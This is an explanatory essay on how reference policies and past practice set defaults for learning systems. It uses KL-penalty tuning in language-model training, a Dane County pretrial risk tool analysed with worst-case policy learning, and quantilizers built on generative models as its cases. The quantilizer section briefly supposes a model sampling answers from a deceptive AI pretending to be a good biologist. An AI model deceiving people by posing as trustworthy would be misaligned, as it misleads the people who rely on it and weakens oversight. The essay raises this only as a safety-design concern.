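Designers can instead choose a reference for its quality, as the two studies that swapped reference policies did. Among repairs to the reference itself, this one has the best direct evidence. Scores rose by about 4 points in each study's favorable cases, although Tulu 2 gained less than 1 point. Both studies used automatic judges to measure how well a model follows instructions, so they don't show that a better reference is safer or fairer.

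Most of the effort goes into finding or training the baseline. Yuan and colleagues needed a model that had gone through another round of preference training. Designers also have to retune the penalty, because the best β in Liu and colleagues' experiments was 1 with a suitable stronger reference but 0.01 or 0.02 with the model's own starting version. A designer who switched references but kept the old β would have missed some of the benefit.

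### Collecting data where coverage is thin

These changes to weights or references add no evidence about an option that people rarely tried. New data can add that evidence, and the amount needed depends on the smallest benefit the system should be able to detect. In the hospital example, a treatment that improved outcomes by 0.05 needed more than 400 records to replace the default. With the same penalty, one that improved them by 0.02 would need more than 2,500, and one that improved them by 0.01 would need more than 10,000.

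Someone has to decide to run a trial and accept the risk to its patients. Deleting unsafe records steered simulated robots away from danger. This is much easier than running a trial, but it can only make options less familiar.

Language model developers can alternate between generating new answers and training on people's comparisons of them. Raheja and Pochhi explain that this helps because a good answer missing from a fixed dataset provides no training signal. Each round requires either new human ratings or an automatic judge, which may have its own biases.

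More ratings help only if they cover what the existing data lack. Halpern and colleagues point out that a reward model has to generalize to new answers, new prompts and people who never gave a rating. Another thousand ratings from the same people on the same prompts would do little to help it generalize to new prompts or new people. Broader coverage soon requires many raters. Ali and colleagues needed more than a thousand people to rate 1,761 responses on a single theme, and those people came from only two countries.

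## Who sets the default when an AI is kept close to past behavior?

In the earlier drug example, a program recommended drug A because a supplier had once offered the hospital a discount. Whoever accepted the discount was managing a budget and had no reason to think about what a program would later recommend. Defaults often come from a chain of choices by people who never meet. The table shows this chain for a program that learns from hospital records. Its last column is inferred from what each job involves.

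| Choice | Who makes it | Do they know they are setting a default? |
|---|---|---|
| What to do | Doctors choosing treatments | Probably not. They are treating a patient. |
| Whose actions to record | Managers deciding which wards and outcomes to log | Probably not. They are keeping medical and billing records. |
| What to filter out | Analysts deleting incomplete entries | Partly. They know they are shaping a dataset, but may not know that a deleted option becomes unfamiliar. |
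| Which record to use as the reference | Developers | Yes |
| How strong to make the penalty | Developers tuning the system | Partly. They know they are limiting departures, but may see it as a technical setting. |

A similar chain of choices sets the default for language models. Reddit users shared links to pages they found interesting, and OpenAI later used such links to help define good text for GPT-3. In the experiments that swapped reference policies, the researchers picked the penalty strength that scored best on a benchmark. That is a sensible way to tune a model, but it doesn't address how much past behavior should constrain the model.

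The last choice, the strength of the KL penalty, determines how much the earlier ones matter, because a penalty of zero removes the direct pull of the reference. Filtering is harder to undo, because no penalty above zero will bring back an option that the reference policy never chooses. The developers who set the penalty are the most likely to know that they are setting a default, but they usually know the least about why the doctors acted as they did.

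Some methods at least make the choice of default explicit. *SNPL* (2025), a method for learning from experiments, gives guarantees about how several outcomes will change relative to a "pre-specified baseline policy". Someone has to choose that baseline, and the guarantee holds whether or not the baseline is a good one.

### A risk score that never varied

*Safe Policy Learning through Extrapolation* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2025) studies a default that somebody wrote deliberately. In Dane County, Wisconsin, a judge decides soon after an arrest whether to release the person on a signature bond, which requires no money up front, or require cash bail. The judge receives advice from a tool called the Public Safety Assessment (PSA). It scores the risk that the person will miss a court date and the risk of a new crime, each from 1 to 6, and flags people at elevated risk of a new violent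 crime. The scores depend on age, current charges and criminal history, but not on race or gender.

According to the *Supplemental Appendix to "Safe Policy Learning through Extrapolation"*, anyone with at least 4 points gets the violence flag. A current violent charge adds 2 points, or 3 if the person is 20 or younger. A pending charge and a previous conviction add 1 point each, and previous violent convictions add 1 or 2 more. A 30-year-old arrested for a violent offense, with another charge pending and one earlier violent conviction, would have 5 points. A second part of the tool, the Decision Making Framework, turns the scores into a recommendation. It automatically recommends cash bail and the closest supervision for anyone with the flag.

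The data come from an experiment with 1,891 cases before one judge, who was randomly assigned to see the assessment in 948 of them. The experiment never varied what the assessment recommended. Everyone with 5 points got the flag and nobody with 3 points did.

Statisticians call this a lack of overlap. Overlap means people in the same situation had some chance of receiving each of the available actions. Hospital records often have overlap because doctors disagree, but a fixed formula gives everyone with the same risk factors the same result. A million more cases under the same formula would still include no one with 5 points and no flag.

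Standard methods fail here because they divide by the probability of the recorded action. For an alternative that the formula never chose, the calculation becomes zero divided by zero. According to the appendix, if an analyst treats this undefined value as zero, one common method will always recommend the existing rule under ordinary assumptions about costs, so an arbitrary convention would determine the recommendation.

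### Assuming the worst about each change

Ben-Michael and colleagues instead work out how bad each change could be. For the violence flag, the method has three steps:

1. At each point total, compare cases where the judge saw the assessment with cases where the judge didn't. This gives the effect of the assessment as it stands.
2. Assume that the effect changes only gradually from one point total to the next. This gives a range of possible effects for combinations that never occurred, such as 5 points without a flag.
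3. Score every candidate rule by the worst outcome in that range, and choose the rule with the highest score.

Evaluating the existing rule needs no extrapolation, because its results are in the data. A new rule replaces it only if the new one does better even in the worst case. If the assumptions are correct, then with a chosen level of confidence (80% in the main analysis), the new rule will be at least as good as the old one, apart from a margin for sampling error.

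The largest estimated jump between neighboring point totals was 1.6 percentage points for assessments without a flag and 43.3 for assessments with one. In one of the main analyses, the researchers tripled both figures to be safe. The effect of leaving a 5-point person unflagged could then be at most 9.6 percentage points worse than the lowest plausible effect at 3 points. But the tripled figure for flagged assessments is about 130 percentage points per step, so the data put essentially no limit on what would happen if the tool flagged people with fewer than 4 points. The method could therefore find support for removing flags but had almost no basis for adding them.

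The researchers also had to compare the harm of a flag with the harm of a violent offense. They set the harm of a flag at 1 and tried different values for an offense. Suppose that removing 100 flags would, in the worst case, lead to 8 additional violent offenses. Removing the flags avoids 100 units of harm. If an offense is set at 10, the additional offenses add 80 units and the method removes the flags. If an offense is set at 15, they add 120 units and the method keeps the flags, even though the evidence is the same.

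### What the assumed cost changed

When an offense was weighted up to 7 times as heavily as a flag, the method raised the threshold from 4 points to at least 6, even with the allowance for jumps multiplied by ten. A threshold of 6 would flag 95% fewer people, and the 30-year-old in the example would no longer be flagged. With the allowance tripled, the method returned to the existing threshold of 4 once an offense was weighted 13 times as heavily as a flag.

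The case for leniency comes mostly from people with 5 points. Showing the judge their assessments raised the share of cash bail decisions by more than 30 percentage points but didn't meaningfully change the rate of new violent offenses. Among people with 6 points, violent offenses did fall.

A very high cost might be expected to produce a stricter rule. It produced the old one, because the data contained so little information about flagging more people. Ben-Michael and colleagues repeated the analysis for other parts of the tool and with other assumptions:

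| What the method could change | When it kept the existing rule at 80% confidence |
|---|---|
| Threshold for the flag | Offense costs 13 times as much as a flag, or more |
| Points for each risk factor | 14 times or more |
| Points, if risk factors can interact | Any cost above 1 |
| Points, counting the cost of the judge's bail decisions instead of flags | Every cost tested |

The last two rows weaken the case for change. The third row allows, for example, a pending charge to matter more for someone with a violent record. A statistical test found some inconclusive evidence of such interactions among people with the flag. The fourth row uses an arguably better measure of harm, since cash bail affects a person's life more directly than a flag does. But the assessment had small and uncertain effects on the judge's decisions overall, so the method could not show that any change was safe.

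The overall bail recommendation stayed the same because the data were too noisy to support a change. This analysis used the 1,544 cases without an automatic recommendation of cash bail. Only three of the cases that could have shown the effect of recommending bail at a new-crime score of 3 had received that recommendation. The researchers found some possible changes when they ignored statistical uncertainty, but these mostly disappeared when they allowed for even a little of it.

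The researchers posted the study as a preprint, *Safe Policy Learning through Extrapolation*, in 2021, and the journal published a revised version in 2025. In the published abstract, they conclude that the tool could safely classify people as lower risk under a wide range of assumed costs, but that the analysis is uninformative about several parts of the tool.

### The rule's authors and the people who set the cost

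The people who designed the old rule still influence decisions because their rule stays in place when the evidence for changing it is weak. Their design also limited how much anyone could learn from the data. The scores for missed court dates and new crimes each have six levels. To estimate the effects of changing them, even under simple assumptions, researchers would need to observe each value of a risk factor at all six levels, and the formula makes many of those combinations impossible. The six levels may have seemed useful to people designing advice for judges, but they made the scores very hard to revise later.

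Whoever decides how heavily to weigh a violent offense also decides whether the evidence against the old rule is strong enough. Ben-Michael and colleagues declined to set that weight, writing that it would be inappropriate for them to choose because the weight depends on society's preferences. They add that policymakers may need to work it out with the communities affected.

In a survey by Stevenson and Mayson, half of the respondents rated being assaulted as bad as between five days and six months in detention. If a flag were as bad as a month of detention, an assault would be as bad as between one-sixth of a flag and 6 flags, and any figure in that range would support changing the rule. But a flag doesn't always lead to detention. If only one flag in three caused an additional month of it, the upper figure would be 18 flags, which would support keeping the old rule. Two people who agree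 about how bad assault and detention are could therefore disagree about how bad a flag is, because they expect judges to respond to it differently.

Analysts also have some control because they choose the confidence level. A higher level makes it less likely that a new rule will be worse than the old one, but it also makes the method keep the old rule more often. The guarantee applies only to the weights that somebody entered for the outcomes. Ben-Michael and colleagues note that it doesn't extend to people who would weigh the outcomes differently. A rule could be "safe" for a county that cares mainly about violent crime and still be worse for an arrestee who loses a job while in jail.

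### Asking a model what good people would do

Designers might try to avoid depending on one county's rule or one hospital's habits by using the behavior of good people in general. The forum post *Quantilizers and Generative Models* considers this approach for quantilizers, which sample from the top-scoring part of a trusted distribution. Nobody knows how to write down a trusted distribution of human actions, so the post suggests training a language model on human text and prompting it to describe how a good person would carry out a given task. The model's answers and their probabilities would form the trusted distribution.

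The person who writes a prompt may choose the word "good" to describe someone, but the model learns what the word means from how many different writers used it in the texts that survived filtering. Later training on ratings may change that meaning, and ratings from different groups produce somewhat different models. Nobody in this process has to define a good person, so there may be no definition for others to inspect or dispute.

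The choice of whose writing a model learns from could have a large effect on what a quantilizer does. Suppose a patient is close to death, and the model gives a probability of 80% to a good doctor continuing aggressive treatment and 20% to a switch to comfort care. If the score is days of survival, aggressive treatment ranks first, so a quantilizer that samples from the top half of the distribution would always choose it. If the model had learned from other writers and the probabilities were reversed, the quantilizer would choose aggressive treatment only 40% of the time. The writers disagree about what a good doctor does, and quantilization provides no way to resolve that disagreement.

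*Quantilizers and Generative Models* raises a different problem. The model might describe somebody who isn't good but believes they are, and such a person still fits the prompt. Asking for someone "good and extremely capable" would make the answers more useful but also more dangerous. The post gives the example of a biologist whose beneficial invention also makes it easier to engineer a pandemic. Sampling from a smaller top fraction has a similar drawback because it favors answers that are rare in the base distribution, including some that could come from the model playing a deceptive AI that is pretending to be a good biologist.

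A commenter on the post considered the statistical tradeoff less important than the possibility that the training distribution was never safe. Another described a way to add the model's own outputs to its training data, so that its idea of pretty good research would improve over time, but didn't know whether this would be safer. The default would also keep changing after people had stopped choosing what went into it.

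Designers could instead record people they trust, as they do for the imitator that asks for help. Someone would still have to choose those people, and a small panel has its own habits. But the choice would be visible, and anyone who disagreed could argue for different members much more easily than they could object to an average of millions of documents.

### Should past practice get the benefit of the doubt?

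One argument for deferring to an established rule is that its results are known. Ben-Michael and colleagues argue that when decisions have serious consequences, policymakers should be able to limit the chance that a new system does worse than the current one. In their simulations, a program that extrapolated from a fixed rule without allowing for the worst case did much worse than the rule. A method that did allow for it improved on the rule on average but fell short of the best possible policy.

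Established rules can also be more predictable. The foundation that funded the PSA's creation published the tool's points and thresholds, so a defense lawyer can work out why a client got the flag. Ben-Michael and colleagues recommend adjusting such a rule slightly rather than replacing it, partly because a large change might not be practical and a more flexible rule probably wouldn't deliver its theoretical benefits.

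The third argument concerns extreme outcomes. *Quantilizers and Generative Models* concludes that sampling from a model of human behavior would probably be "close to as safe as a human", but not much more capable. People make plenty of mistakes, but mostly of kinds that institutions already know how to handle.

Critics can reply that a practice may be common without anyone having endorsed it, as with the discounted drug. People did write Dane County's rule, but as advice for judges, not as a standard that every later proposal would have to beat. A practice may also have been tested and done poorly. At 5 points, the experiment found many more cash bail decisions and no meaningful reduction in violence.

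The other main objection is that worst-case methods require strong evidence for every departure from the old rule but none for keeping it. Ben-Michael and colleagues acknowledge that their method has a "strong bias toward the status quo", and that a lack of strong evidence for change doesn't make the existing rule desirable.

The law starts from a different default, since arrestees are presumed innocent and judges must avoid unnecessary incarceration. That suggests supporters of the flag should have to justify it, because it leads to a recommendation of cash bail. The experiment included a suitable comparison, the cases where the judge saw no assessment. If those had been the default, the tool's supporters would have had to show that flagging people with 5 points prevented enough violence to justify the additional bail, and the results provided little evidence that it did.

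Defenders of the old rule can answer that a small study may miss a real reduction in violence, and that keeping a rule for now doesn't mean approving of it. A policymaker who thinks the burden of proof is too heavy can also lower it by accepting a lower confidence level or giving less weight to the harm that the old rule is supposed to prevent.

Even with these adjustments, the method still focuses on the worst case. Ben-Michael and colleagues mention an alternative, minimax regret, which picks the option whose largest possible loss is smallest, counting a missed improvement as a loss. Suppose a new rule could turn out 0.1 worse than the old one or 0.9 better. The worst-case method keeps the old rule to avoid losing 0.1, while minimax regret picks the new one because keeping the old rule could forgo 0.9. If the new rule could instead be 0.9 worse or 0.1 better, both methods would keep the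 old one.

They also mention a Bayesian approach, which weighs each possibility by how likely it is. If the new rule could only be 0.1 worse or 0.9 better, this approach would adopt it whenever the better result had more than a 10% chance. That seems more reasonable than ignoring the odds, but the data can't supply the odds when the old rule never varied, so an analyst has to assume them. The analyst then gets some of the control that the worst-case method gives to the people who wrote the old rule.

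A county could also get the missing evidence by randomizing the flag for people with 4 or 5 points. Ben-Michael and colleagues note that randomizing an algorithm's recommendations can be impossible for ethical or logistical reasons. Some people would object to leaving a potentially violent person unflagged by chance. But flagging everyone with 5 points also puts people at risk, because it leads to more cash bail with no clear benefit. The county can keep doing that without the approval a trial would need.
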